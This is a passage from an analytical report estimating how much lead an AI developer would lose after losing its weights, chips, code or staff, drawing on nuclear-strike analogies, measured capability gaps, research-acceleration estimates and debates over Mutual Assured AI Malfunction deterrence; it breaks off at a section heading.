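An AI project's chips correspond to the enrichment plant, its weights to the enriched uranium, and its code, data and staff to the know-how. The comparison with Iran then looks like this:

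| Part of the AI project | Nuclear counterpart | Condition in Iran after June 2025 | Lost in which AI cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Enrichment plants | Mostly destroyed or badly damaged | Partly in E |
| Weights | Enriched uranium | Probably mostly intact | Newest model in A, all models in B to E |
| Code, data and staff | Know-how | Mostly intact, but some leading scientists dead | Code and data in C, key staff in D |

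In case B, the project has lost its trained weights but kept the equipment that produced them. This is almost the opposite of Iran's position, since Iran lost most of its enrichment plants but probably kept its enriched uranium. A closer match would be an Iran that had lost its enriched uranium but still had all its centrifuges working. It could start again immediately, and its recovery time would depend mainly on how fast the centrifuges ran. Iran began enriching to 60% in April 2021 and took about four years to build up its stock, although production was much faster towards the end. The AI equivalent is the length of the training run, which is a matter of months.

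None of the attacks described above is a clear example of a state losing its product but keeping its plant. The idea that knowledge can't be bombed comes mostly from cases in which the plant was the main loss, so those cases aren't direct evidence of how long replacing lost weights would take.

Several other differences make recovery easier for the AI project. A developer can copy weights with almost no effort, while every extra kilogram of enriched uranium takes more work. One surviving copy restores the whole model, but a state that finds a tenth of its uranium has only a tenth of its stock. The AI project can also download an open model within hours to help with the rebuild, whereas no state can legally buy weapons-grade uranium for a bomb.

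AI know-how is also mostly written down. Training code is an exact set of instructions that chips can run again, whereas a centrifuge drawing still has to be turned into thousands of precisely made parts. Some skill remains unwritten, as the Marin project found when its training recipe became unstable at a larger model size, but repeating a run at the same size on the same machines should require less of it.

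Recovery is harder for an AI project in one way, because a trained model can write code, check data and suggest experiments, whereas enriched uranium can't help engineers design better centrifuges. A model also contains knowledge that may not exist in the same form anywhere else. A project that loses all its models therefore loses some of its ability to do research along with its product. If the project relies heavily on AI, case B would resemble the killing of scientists in this respect, even if every human researcher was unharmed.

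This loss would hurt most if the staff had come to rely on the models for work they could no longer do well themselves. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument would then apply to people who still had their jobs but had stopped practising their skills. Using a rival's model or an open one would reduce the problem, but might not remove it if the lost model had been much better at research.

### Which cases the lesson covers

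The lesson applies most clearly in case A, where the project still has its older models to help it recover. This puts it in a better position than any of the bombed nuclear programmes.

It also applies in case B, if the researchers can work without their own models. They know how to make the product and still have the plant, so Netanyahu's objection about know-how without infrastructure does not arise. But the nuclear cases don't give a useful estimate of the delay, because the figures of six months for Iran and ten years for Iraq mostly reflect the time needed to build machines and factories, which the AI project would still have. The length of the original training run is a much better guide.

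In case C, the staff remember the main ideas but have to rewrite the code and reassemble the data. Supporters of the lesson usually mean this kind of remembered knowledge, which should let the project avoid repeating most of its research. But as with Fogbank, experienced people may not know every detail the original depended on.

The lesson gives little reassurance in case D, because it depends on the people with the knowledge surviving. How much the project could do would depend on how many experienced staff remained and how good its records were. The remaining staff might finish a training run but be less able to tell why the new model was worse than the old one, a problem roughly similar to Albright's concern about the reliability of an Iranian bomb.

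Case E most closely resembles what happened in Iraq, Syria and Iran. Iraq and Syria never rebuilt the reactors they lost, and there is no public evidence that Iran has repaired its main enrichment plants. An AI project that could buy or rent chips from several companies would probably do much better than these countries, since such chips are ordinary commercial products. A project that depended on a foreign supplier could end up in Iraq's position if that supplier refused to sell it more chips. It would then have to train on its surviving chips, however good its recipe and staff were.

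## Measured gaps between AI developers and the lead a delay would cost

The months a project spends rebuilding its model matter more if a rival is close behind. In 2026, estimates of how far followers trailed the leading AI developers ranged from a few weeks to about eight months, depending on the follower and the tests researchers used.

### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, the best open model trailed the best closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) by an average of four months between January and May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. In a report, Mozilla also put the gap at four months for Chinese open models, according to the Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In an Epoch AI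 analysis that predates Kimi K3, Chinese models of all kinds have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

Government testers have published their own estimates of the gap. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, from June, was about as capable as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a gap of six months. In cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February, a gap of only four months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a similar result with its own hacking tests. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the best open models are four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten through most of 2025.

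The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 suddenly narrowed the gap. K3 beat GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on the index of the rating company Artificial Analysis, and only the very recent Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did better. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that a gap of six to eight months had shrunk to weeks. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) made a stronger claim, because K3 had also beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a test of front-end coding.

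K3 did much worse at hacking. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. It never achieved the most serious kind of exploit in 41 attempts, while the best models managed it in about 20. The two institutes did not convert these results into a lag in months.

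박 (2026), in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*, reports that by October Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was fourth on the Artificial Analysis index, three points below the best American model. DeepSeek came second overall in a cybersecurity ranking, so the weakness in hacking may not have lasted.

American companies are closer to each other. The table uses Epoch AI's scores as of 28 May 2026, when OpenAI led with GPT-5.5 Pro at 159.4. Each developer's gap is the time since a rival first beat its best model's score.

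| Developer | Best model | Score | A rival first beat this score on | Gap (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 5 March 2026 | 2.8 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 19 February 2026 | 3.2 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 5 February 2026 | 3.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 18 November 2025 | 6.3 |

Estimates of the gaps between the American companies are very rough, because the uncertainty ranges of their scores overlap. First place also changed often. Google took it in November 2025, OpenAI in December, Google again in February and OpenAI again in March.

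### How test scores become months

CAISI treats models like students and test questions like exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model answers correctly is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

Software then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, which here cover 35 models on 16 tests. On CAISI's published scale, every 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the time a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

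The last step is to find an older leading model with the same ability and count the months between the two release dates. For V4 Pro, released in April 2026, the older model was GPT-5, released in August 2025.

A follower's score rarely matches an earlier leading model's exactly, because new models come out only every few weeks or months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 lists three ways around this: use the next leading model above the follower, use the next one below, or fit smooth lines through the scores. The choice matters for Kimi K2.6, which came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5). Counting from Gemini 3 Pro gives a gap of five months, counting from GPT-5 gives more than eight, and a straight line from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 gives about seven. scaling01 prefers fitted lines, which seems right for a rough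 estimate of lead because they depend least on any one model's release date.

Epoch AI's four months come from a more lenient rule. For each day, Epoch finds the latest date on which the leading model was not clearly better than the best open one. It recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counts the open model as level if it scores higher in at least 5% of them. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the average gap grows to six months. The average difference in scores was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out eight and a half months apart. Estimates from the same data therefore range from four to eight and a half months, depending on the method.

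Some reports give the gap as a percentage instead. TNW's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) put the difference between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7% in April. In July, Bloomberg Intelligence put it at a "record-low" 6%, according to TNW's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) described a gap of about 3% as the lowest on record. These figures must come from different indexes, and converting any of them to months requires knowing how fast scores on that index rise.

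### Tuned tests and unreleased models

The choice of tests can change the measured gap more than the mathematics used to calculate it can. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro was level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results and included some that developers could not have trained on. In one of these, models rewrite a program in another programming language, and V4 Pro scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. On competition mathematics problems the scores were 97% and 100%, so a comparison that relied on such easy tests would have found almost no gap.

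GLM-5.2 fits the same pattern. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on the program-rewriting test. Developers can tune a model to public tests, and Epoch AI suspects that open developers do this more aggressively.

A follower that trains on a leader's outputs may also copy some skills better than others. The Decoder links K3's weak hacking results to the allegations of distillation.

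Unreleased models make the true gap larger than the measured one. Epoch AI can score only models with enough public test results, and leading developers sometimes hold back their best model for safety or commercial reasons. If a project's newest model was still secret when its weights were lost (which is likely in case A), the published gap would not change, even though the project would have lost part of its lead.

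A measured gap also differs from a lead. The gap is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level, while the lead is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The two are equal only if the follower makes that progress as fast as the leader did.

### The lost-lead formula

Let D be the recovery time in months. While the leader rebuilds, the follower advances at a pace f and the leader's research continues at a pace r, both as shares of normal. A normal pace (f or r = 1) means one month of progress per month. Then

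new lead = old lead − D × (f − r)

The table shows the result for an old lead of seven months, the average gap between American and Chinese models. The values of D, f and r are illustrative, not estimates.

| D (months) | f | r | New lead (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 5 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

In the last row the former leader ends up two months behind.

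Progress during the rebuild does not show immediately. In the second row, the leader has its old model back after four months and the follower has advanced by four months, so the visible lead is three months. The other two months of lead, from better methods and a partly trained successor, appear when the successor comes out. Likewise, the project with a six-month lead in the earlier example recovered in three months while its research continued at two thirds of the normal pace, so its eventual lead was 6 − 3 × (1 − 2/3) = 5 months.

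If the follower keeps its normal pace, each month the leader's schedule slips takes a month off its lead. A project that recovers slowly but continues its research could therefore lose less of its lead than one that recovers quickly but stops all other work.

### What sets the leader's pace

Research and the rebuild both need chips, which lowers r. If the researchers relied on the lost models for their work, r falls further. No published study seems to have measured r.

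Suppose rebuilding the lost models would take two months on all the project's chips and proportionally longer on fewer, with the remaining chips used for research. The next table shows the lead the project would lose to a rival working at its normal pace, first if the project's researchers work equally well without the models, then if they get half as much out of each chip.

| Share of chips for the rebuild | Recovery time (months) | Lead lost, research unaffected | Lead lost, research half as productive |
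|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Half | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| A quarter | 8 | 2 | 5 |

If the researchers do not need the models, how the project divides its chips makes no difference to its final lead. If they do, each month without the models reduces the lead substantially, and the project should rebuild them as fast as it can. A training run cannot use unlimited chips efficiently, so the best share of chips to spend on rebuilding is probably below 100%.

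Real projects may be able to continue some research while they retrain. On Denain and Wu's figures, a 90-day run using as much computation as OpenAI's final training runs use in a year would take about 40% of its research chips. If researchers could work normally with the rest, r would be about 0.6, and a four-month recovery would reduce a seven-month lead to 5.4 months. Chips that no longer serve users could raise r further. In case E, fewer chips are available for both retraining and research, so D rises and r falls.

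The nearest real evidence on how much chips matter comes from China. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. This is a company's forecast from unnamed sources, and Moonshot would still have its models, unlike a project that had lost its weights.

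### What sets the follower's pace

Over several years, f has been close to 1. The gap between open and closed models has stayed at three to four months since 2023, which could not have happened if followers had been much slower than the leaders. At times followers have been faster. The midpoint of AISI's range fell from eight months to five and a half in about a year, which corresponds to an f of roughly 1.2. At that pace, stopping research for four months would reduce a leader's seven-month lead to 2.2 months.

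A follower that learns from the leader's outputs should slow down when it loses access to them. A Reuters review of Chinese documents, carried by AsiaOne, suggests that many Chinese developers learn this way. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes the delay of Z.ai's GLM-5.5 partly to new measures by OpenAI and Anthropic to block distillation. New American limits on overseas data centres came at about the same time, so we can't tell how much of the delay came from losing the outputs. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind under the combined pressure.

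If only one company lost its weights, its followers would probably slow down less, because they would still have the outputs they had already collected and could switch to another leader's model. They would slow down a lot only if the lost model was far better than the alternatives.

A company that mostly copies the leader can use the lost model's saved outputs to come close to matching it, but needs its own research to surpass it. The case in which the old leader ends up two months behind is therefore more believable when the rival is another frontier developer.

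### Several rivals close behind

A leader with several close rivals can lose first place even if it recovers quickly. Suppose three rivals are one, two and seven months behind and keep moving at their normal pace, while the leader takes four months to recover with r = 0.5. Its lead over each rival falls by two months, which puts it one month behind the first, level with the second and five months ahead of the third.

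The loss would be smaller for a country than for the company. If the best American developer were seven months ahead of China and two months ahead of the second-best American developer, losing its models would cut the country's lead by at most two months, to five, because the second developer would take over. If first place changed hands as often as it did in early 2026, the country might lose hardly any of its lead. The country's loss would be larger if the same event hit several companies, or if one company had a secret model far ahead of everyone else's.

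### Customers and revenue

The formula leaves out lost revenue. A company that cannot serve its users loses their payments during the outage, and some users will not come back. No AI developer has had an outage of several months, so the size of this loss is unknown.

Customers would probably move their routine work to other models first. Augusto Marietti, chief executive of the software company Kong, told Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that use of open models had surged because the flagship models were "too expensive". An investor in the same article expected open models to eventually handle 95% of companies' queries. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI put the cost per task at $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2, based on the developers' advertised prices. A customer who had to switch during an outage might find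 the cheaper model good enough and stay with it.

Losing revenue can also slow research by leaving less money for chips. Suppose a quarter of the customers never return and the company's spending on chips falls by the same fraction. If its computing power would otherwise have tripled every year, having a quarter less would set it back about three months, as much as many of the delays above. Some of the lost revenue would go to rivals, who could use it to buy more chips.

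In case A the company could keep serving last year's model, which would limit the damage. In case B it could offer an open model under its own name, but that would leave fewer chips for the rebuild. A company with plenty of cash might prefer to put every chip into the rebuild, while one that needed its monthly income might have to accept a longer delay. A government project without paying customers would not face this choice.

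## Simulations of setbacks when AI does much of the research

How much lead a project loses depends partly on how well its researchers can work without the lost models. By late 2026, AI was doing a large share of the research at leading developers. A company in case B would therefore lose much of its research capacity along with its product, and the same delay could reduce its lead more than it would have a few years earlier.

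### How much AI speeds up research

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining the company's internal test results, computing and staffing records and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in training computation did not explain this. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

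The estimate is uncertain because different ways of analysing the tests give results from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

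Anthropic's own estimates were slightly lower. In a public report in August, the company said the speed-up from AI was significant but less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that report, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In the documentation for its Claude Opus 5.5 model, Anthropic estimated a factor of at least 1.5, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

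If AI doubles the speed of progress, it must be adding much more than one extra researcher for each human one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the assessment. The argument has three steps:

1. Models improve through better methods and through more training computation. If computation grows no faster than before, methods must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
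2. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour. If chips for experiments and labour matter equally, the amount of labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, so by a factor of four to nine.
3. Researchers make the easiest discoveries first. After several months of faster progress, they need still more labour to keep up the pace, perhaps ten times as much as they would have without AI.

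Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12, which is close to this but may be too high. Kwa (2026), also of METR, started instead from the amount of code Anthropic's contributors merged per day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If the code was of similar quality, this implies that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Kwa adds that others at METR disagree.

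OpenAI has published measures of activity, which are harder to convert into a speed of research. *the work now within reach* says that in mid-August OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 working days of agents' effort for every human working day. Agents therefore accounted for about three quarters of the working days, although a day of an agent's work may be worth much less than a day of a person's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company has an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge the results, and the company expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its measures of activity.

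The agents' skills are also uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's November figures, they completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help. They failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the work of running a trained model. Their success with training-run checks matters because a project retraining a lost model would have to do those checks by hand or with someone else's model.

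Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that influential forecasts greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, extrapolating from benchmarks gives task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data show agents can handle. The factor is 41 for Google. METR's estimate doesn't depend on these task lengths, but much of its evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the objection about messy real work applies to it too.

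### How much slower research would be without the models

These estimates give a rough value for r, the share of its normal research pace that a project keeps while it rebuilds. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a forecast by the AI Futures Project, converts METR's findings into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. A project that lost this help would slow to 1/1.7, or about 59%, of its current pace.

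Cotra's argument suggests a larger fall, with overall progress dropping to somewhat less than half its current speed. Cutting research labour to a tenth would slow the discovery of new methods by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten. Methods had been improving at two to three times their old pace, so they would return to that pace or fall below it, because the remaining people would face harder problems than they did a year ago.

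In case A, the project still has older models. One version of the AI Futures Project's calculation assumes that AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026. If that factor reflects what the May models could do, a project that had to return to them in November would keep 1.2/1.7, or about 71%, of its pace. In case B, an open model several months behind the frontier might do about as well. The slowdown could be smaller, because some of the gain since May probably came from better tools and working habits, which the project would keep.

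These falls look modest if recovery is short. If the rival keeps its normal pace and recovery takes four months, a project slowed to 59% of its normal pace loses 1.6 months of lead, and one slowed to 71% loses 1.2 months. Both losses would be larger if the calculation included the chips that the rebuild takes away from research.

AI projects could soon depend much more on their models. Lifland and colleagues now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point when a company would rather fire all its human researchers than do without its AI. Their simple extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, while their full model gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match the speed-up of 1.7.

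By this definition, losing all the models would slow research more at first than losing all the researchers. But the project could retrain its models in months if enough people knew how to run the training, whereas it might never replace its best staff. The forecast is also very new. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecasting model gave a less than 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November.

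### A three-month loss at three times the speed

Suppose AI lets a project do research at three times its old speed, and the project then loses its models for three months. Without the loss, it would have made as much progress in those three months as it used to make in nine. If its research stops completely while a rival continues at three times the old speed, the rival gains nine months on it, measured at the old speed. A project that had been six months ahead by that measure would end up three months behind.

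The result depends on what both sides can still do:

| Project's research during the rebuild | Rival's research | Change in lead (months at the old pace) |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Three times the old pace | −9 |
| Old pace | Three times the old pace | −6 |
| Stopped | Old pace | −3 |
| Old pace | Old pace | 0 |

The second row probably describes case B better than the first, because the researchers can still work by themselves. In the last row, the project loses only its advantage over a rival that gets no research speedup from AI.

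The loss in the first row is still three calendar months. But a rival working at three times the old speed needs only two months to cover a lead that would once have taken it six. Recovery time doesn't shrink in the same way, since it depends mainly on how long the chips take to repeat the training run. A given recovery time therefore erases more of a project's lead when research is faster, provided that the rival's research is also faster.

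### Davidson's model of self-accelerating progress

So far the speed has been constant. If better AI makes research faster, and faster research makes better AI, progress could keep accelerating. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson, examines whether having to train each new generation of models would stall this acceleration.

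The note assumes that AI already does all AI research. It uses a semi-endogenous growth model, in which a better research workforce speeds up progress but each further improvement takes more work. Software doubles when developers can get the same result with half the computation. What matters most is N, the number of times software must double before the pace of progress doubles. If software initially doubles every τ months, its pace after S doublings is

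pace = 2^(S/N) / τ

doublings per month. A small N means fast acceleration. Davidson's median estimate is about 5, but it could be as low as 2 or higher than 10.

Retraining adds a second step to each cycle, so developers must also halve the training time to make the whole cycle twice as fast. One doubling of software lets them do this by training an equally good model with half the computation, if they can divide the work among enough chips. The pace of the whole process then doubles after six software doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer. If N, the number of doublings needed without retraining, were only 1, retraining would raise it to 2, a much bigger change.

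Davidson also built two spreadsheets that start on the day AI takes over all research. A training run of 10²⁹ operations has just finished, and software is doubling about once a month, roughly ten times as fast as in early 2025. In the first spreadsheet, all the chips from that run go to research and every discovery takes effect immediately. In the second, half go to research and half continue training the model, so discoveries improve it only gradually. The table shows how many months pass before software becomes infinitely good in each spreadsheet. In reality, progress would reach some other limit.

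| N | Initial doubling time | No retraining | Retraining, 100-day first run | Retraining, 30-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.4 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 3 | 10 | not given |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the process take about three times as long if the first run took 100 days, and about twice as long if it took 30. These delays are much larger than the 20% in the simple analysis because, in that analysis, developers gradually shorten their runs as software progress speeds up. In the spreadsheets, automation arrives suddenly, while training still takes 100 or 30 days.

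Part of the difference between the two spreadsheets must come from giving research only half as many chips. The note also says that the AI becomes 100 times as productive after 200 days, in proportion to its total training, but its table shows total training rising only 13-fold. Davidson asks readers to place less confidence than usual in the methods and conclusions.

### One forced retraining

Davidson did not design the model to simulate the loss of a project's weights. In the second spreadsheet, the weights always survive, and new training adds to the old. (Ege Erdil made another version in which developers must train each model from scratch.) But the second spreadsheet's numbers allow a rough calculation for case B.

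The note measures a model's training in effective operations, so each actual operation counts for more as methods improve. After 60 days, the total has grown from 10²⁹ to 1.6 × 10²⁹, and each new operation counts as four of the original ones. The chips can perform 10²⁷ operations a day, which count as 4 × 10²⁷ effective operations with the new methods. If the project lost its weights on that day but kept its methods, it could repeat the equivalent of all its training in 40 days, compared with the 100 days its original run took.

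A rival that had been level with the project would continue to improve during those 40 days. By day 100 it would have 2.5 × 10²⁹ effective operations, about 1.6 times as many as the rebuilt model. Rapid progress in methods therefore speeds recovery, but it also means that each lost day puts the project further behind. That progress would not help a project in case C that had lost its record of the methods, unless its staff remembered them. The staff might never have learned much of what the AI systems had discovered.

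After recovering, the project would follow the same path as its rival, 40 days behind. The delay would stay the same, but the difference in capability would grow because the path gets steeper. The simpler model without retraining shows this for two equal projects with N = 4.3 and an initial doubling time of 1.4 months. If one stands still for the first three months, its rival's software is about 6 times as efficient at the end of that time. The ratio is 25 after six months and nearly 1,400 after eight.

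The last figure is unrealistic because the model's output is then less than a month from diverging to infinity. In practice, the leader would reach a limit and slow down, and the follower would reach it about three months later. How much this delay matters depends on what the leader can do in the meantime.

A project could also use an open model as a partial substitute for its own models during the rebuild. Davidson points out that some improvements, such as better prompts and tools, don't require retraining. The project could apply many of these to the open model within days. It would then have some automated researchers, though perhaps much weaker ones.

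### Simulated losses of chips

A 2026 simulation modelled a different kind of setback, in which attacks destroy computing power in the United States or China. It used a forecast of global chip supply, estimates of each country's share, and the AI Futures Project's model of how computing power drives software progress. It then compared how long a country would take to train a model of a given capability with and without an attack.

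The simulation covered three levels of damage. In the lightest, the attack destroys either existing chips or the factories that supply new ones. In the middle level, it destroys both, and in the heaviest, it also keeps destroying new chips as they come into use. The estimated delay across these scenarios is roughly one to five years. For an attack in the last year before superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything), no scenario produced a delay of more than three years.

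Destroying existing chips alone had surprisingly little effect, even when the country lost 90% of them, because planned deliveries of new chips can exceed the loss. For example, a country might expect its computing power to triple in a year, from 1 unit to 3. If it loses 90% of the first unit but still receives the 2 new units, it has 2.1 units after a year, or 70% of what it expected. At that rate of growth, it is only about four months behind its original plan for computing power.

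Losing the supply of new chips caused a peak delay almost ten times as long. The delay shrank for attacks close to the end of development, because the country had already installed most of the chips it needed.

A country could also recover by pooling its surviving chips. In the simulation, the leading company received nine tenths of these chips and of all later additions, and used them only for research and development. Pooling nearly eliminated the delay in the middle scenario. In some of the lighter scenarios, the leading company ended up with more chips than it would have had without the attack. However, the simulation assumes that the country keeps building data centres as planned. Private investors might well stop funding them, and the government would then have to pay.

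These results cover only part of the loss in case E, where the project loses much of its compute. The simulation leaves the models, code and staff intact, so automated researchers keep improving the software on the remaining chips. In case E the automated researchers would be lost too, so the delay would probably be longer than in the simulation. The simulation gives no estimate for case B, which involves no loss of chips.

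The simulation also depends heavily on its model of software progress. If AI is already speeding up research more than the AI Futures Project expected, better methods might make up for lost chips sooner and shorten the delays. But faster research could equally leave too few chips for experiments, and each lost chip would then matter more.

### Could a temporary loss become permanent?

A delay of three years, or even three months, might be enough for a rival to win. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart raised the possibility that, if the United States and China were neck and neck or China was slightly ahead, a project sabotaged just as automated research takes off "may have permanently lost". Thiergart did not claim to know how long recovery could take before it was too late, but suggested that it might be days, weeks or months.

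This is consistent with the simulation, which measures how much later a country reaches a given capability. A country can recover fully from a setback and still reach that capability second. Davidson's model includes only one AI developer, so it also cannot show who wins.

For the loss to be permanent, a rival would have to take the lead during the rebuild and then use it to stop the project from catching up. Staying ahead would not be enough if progress eventually slowed near a limit, because the project could then catch up. A rival could easily take the lead when several developers are within a few months of each other. None of the models here covers whether it could then block the project, which depends on what very advanced AI would allow its owner to do. Thiergart's possibility is therefore hard to rule out, but the argument for it includes no estimate.

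The danger also depends on progress continuing to accelerate after AI takes over the research. If the speed-up levelled off at a factor of three, the project in the earlier example would lose at most nine months of progress, and might be able to make that up. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

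## Arguments about whether months of delay would deter a state

A government that threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project hopes the threat alone will make the rival hold back. Experts disagree about whether the prospect of losing a few months would deter a state. Most of their arguments are about Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the 2025 proposal mentioned at the start.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

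Hendrycks and colleagues named MAIM after Mutual Assured Destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. They argue that a state with sole control of a superintelligence could dominate all others, and that a state that lost control of one would endanger everybody. Rivals would therefore sabotage any project that seemed about to build one, and states that expected sabotage would not try. They expect this situation to arise by default and want governments to make it more stable.

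The threatened measures escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on AI facilities, and finally to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) explains that starting with milder measures gives the other side a chance to back down. Destroying a project's weights without harming its buildings or people would presumably be one of the milder measures.

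Nuclear deterrence threatens revenge after an attack, while MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a reason for acting that early. In its model of a nuclear stand-off, striking first pays only if the prize is worth more than

(I + (1 − π) × D) / π

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of the attempt. If π is 10%, the prize must be worth more than nine times D plus ten times I, so a sensible state does not attack. The paper argues that the winner of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most tasks as well as people) would have no retaliation to fear, because it would dominate the loser completely. If that is right, a threat against the racer has to take effect before the race is over.

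The chapter that sets out MAIM gives no figure for how long sabotage would delay a project. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) come closer in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics in which they hope MAIM can hold off dangerous projects "for some years", until states can check on each other reliably. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) include recovery time, at least indirectly, among their open research questions when they ask how long an actor would need to build a data centre or reach a given capability from different starting points.

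### Denial and punishment

Deterrence by denial discourages an action by making it likely to fail, for example by sabotaging an AI project. Deterrence by punishment threatens to leave the actor worse off even if the action succeeds, for example by attacking targets unrelated to AI. MIRI notes that denial is often considered more stable and less likely to escalate, but that it may be too weak unless it makes failure almost certain.

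A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a state expects to gain G by racing to superintelligence instead of holding back. If sabotage succeeds with probability q, and the resulting delay destroys a share d of the gain, then racing is still worth

(1 − q × d) × G

before costs. If sabotage works half the time and the delay destroys a fifth of the gain, the threat lowers the value of racing by only 10%. If racing costs a twentieth of what the state hopes to gain, q × d has to exceed 95% before the state prefers to hold back. A delay of a few months could destroy that much of the gain only if nearly all of it came from being first and a rival was close behind. Otherwise the threat has to include some punishment.

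The threatened state can also use denial, by making sabotage less likely to work. Karl Mueller of RAND lists defensive measures, including hardening, concealment, spare capacity and the ability to rebuild, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A project that could retrain its models in two weeks would give an attacker little reason to take risks. However, Mueller points out that denial works only if attacking has serious downsides for the attacker, because even a tiny chance of success may be worth taking when an attack has almost none.

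So a short recovery time weakens the threat twice: the racing state has less to fear, and the attacker has less to gain.

### Why months may be too little

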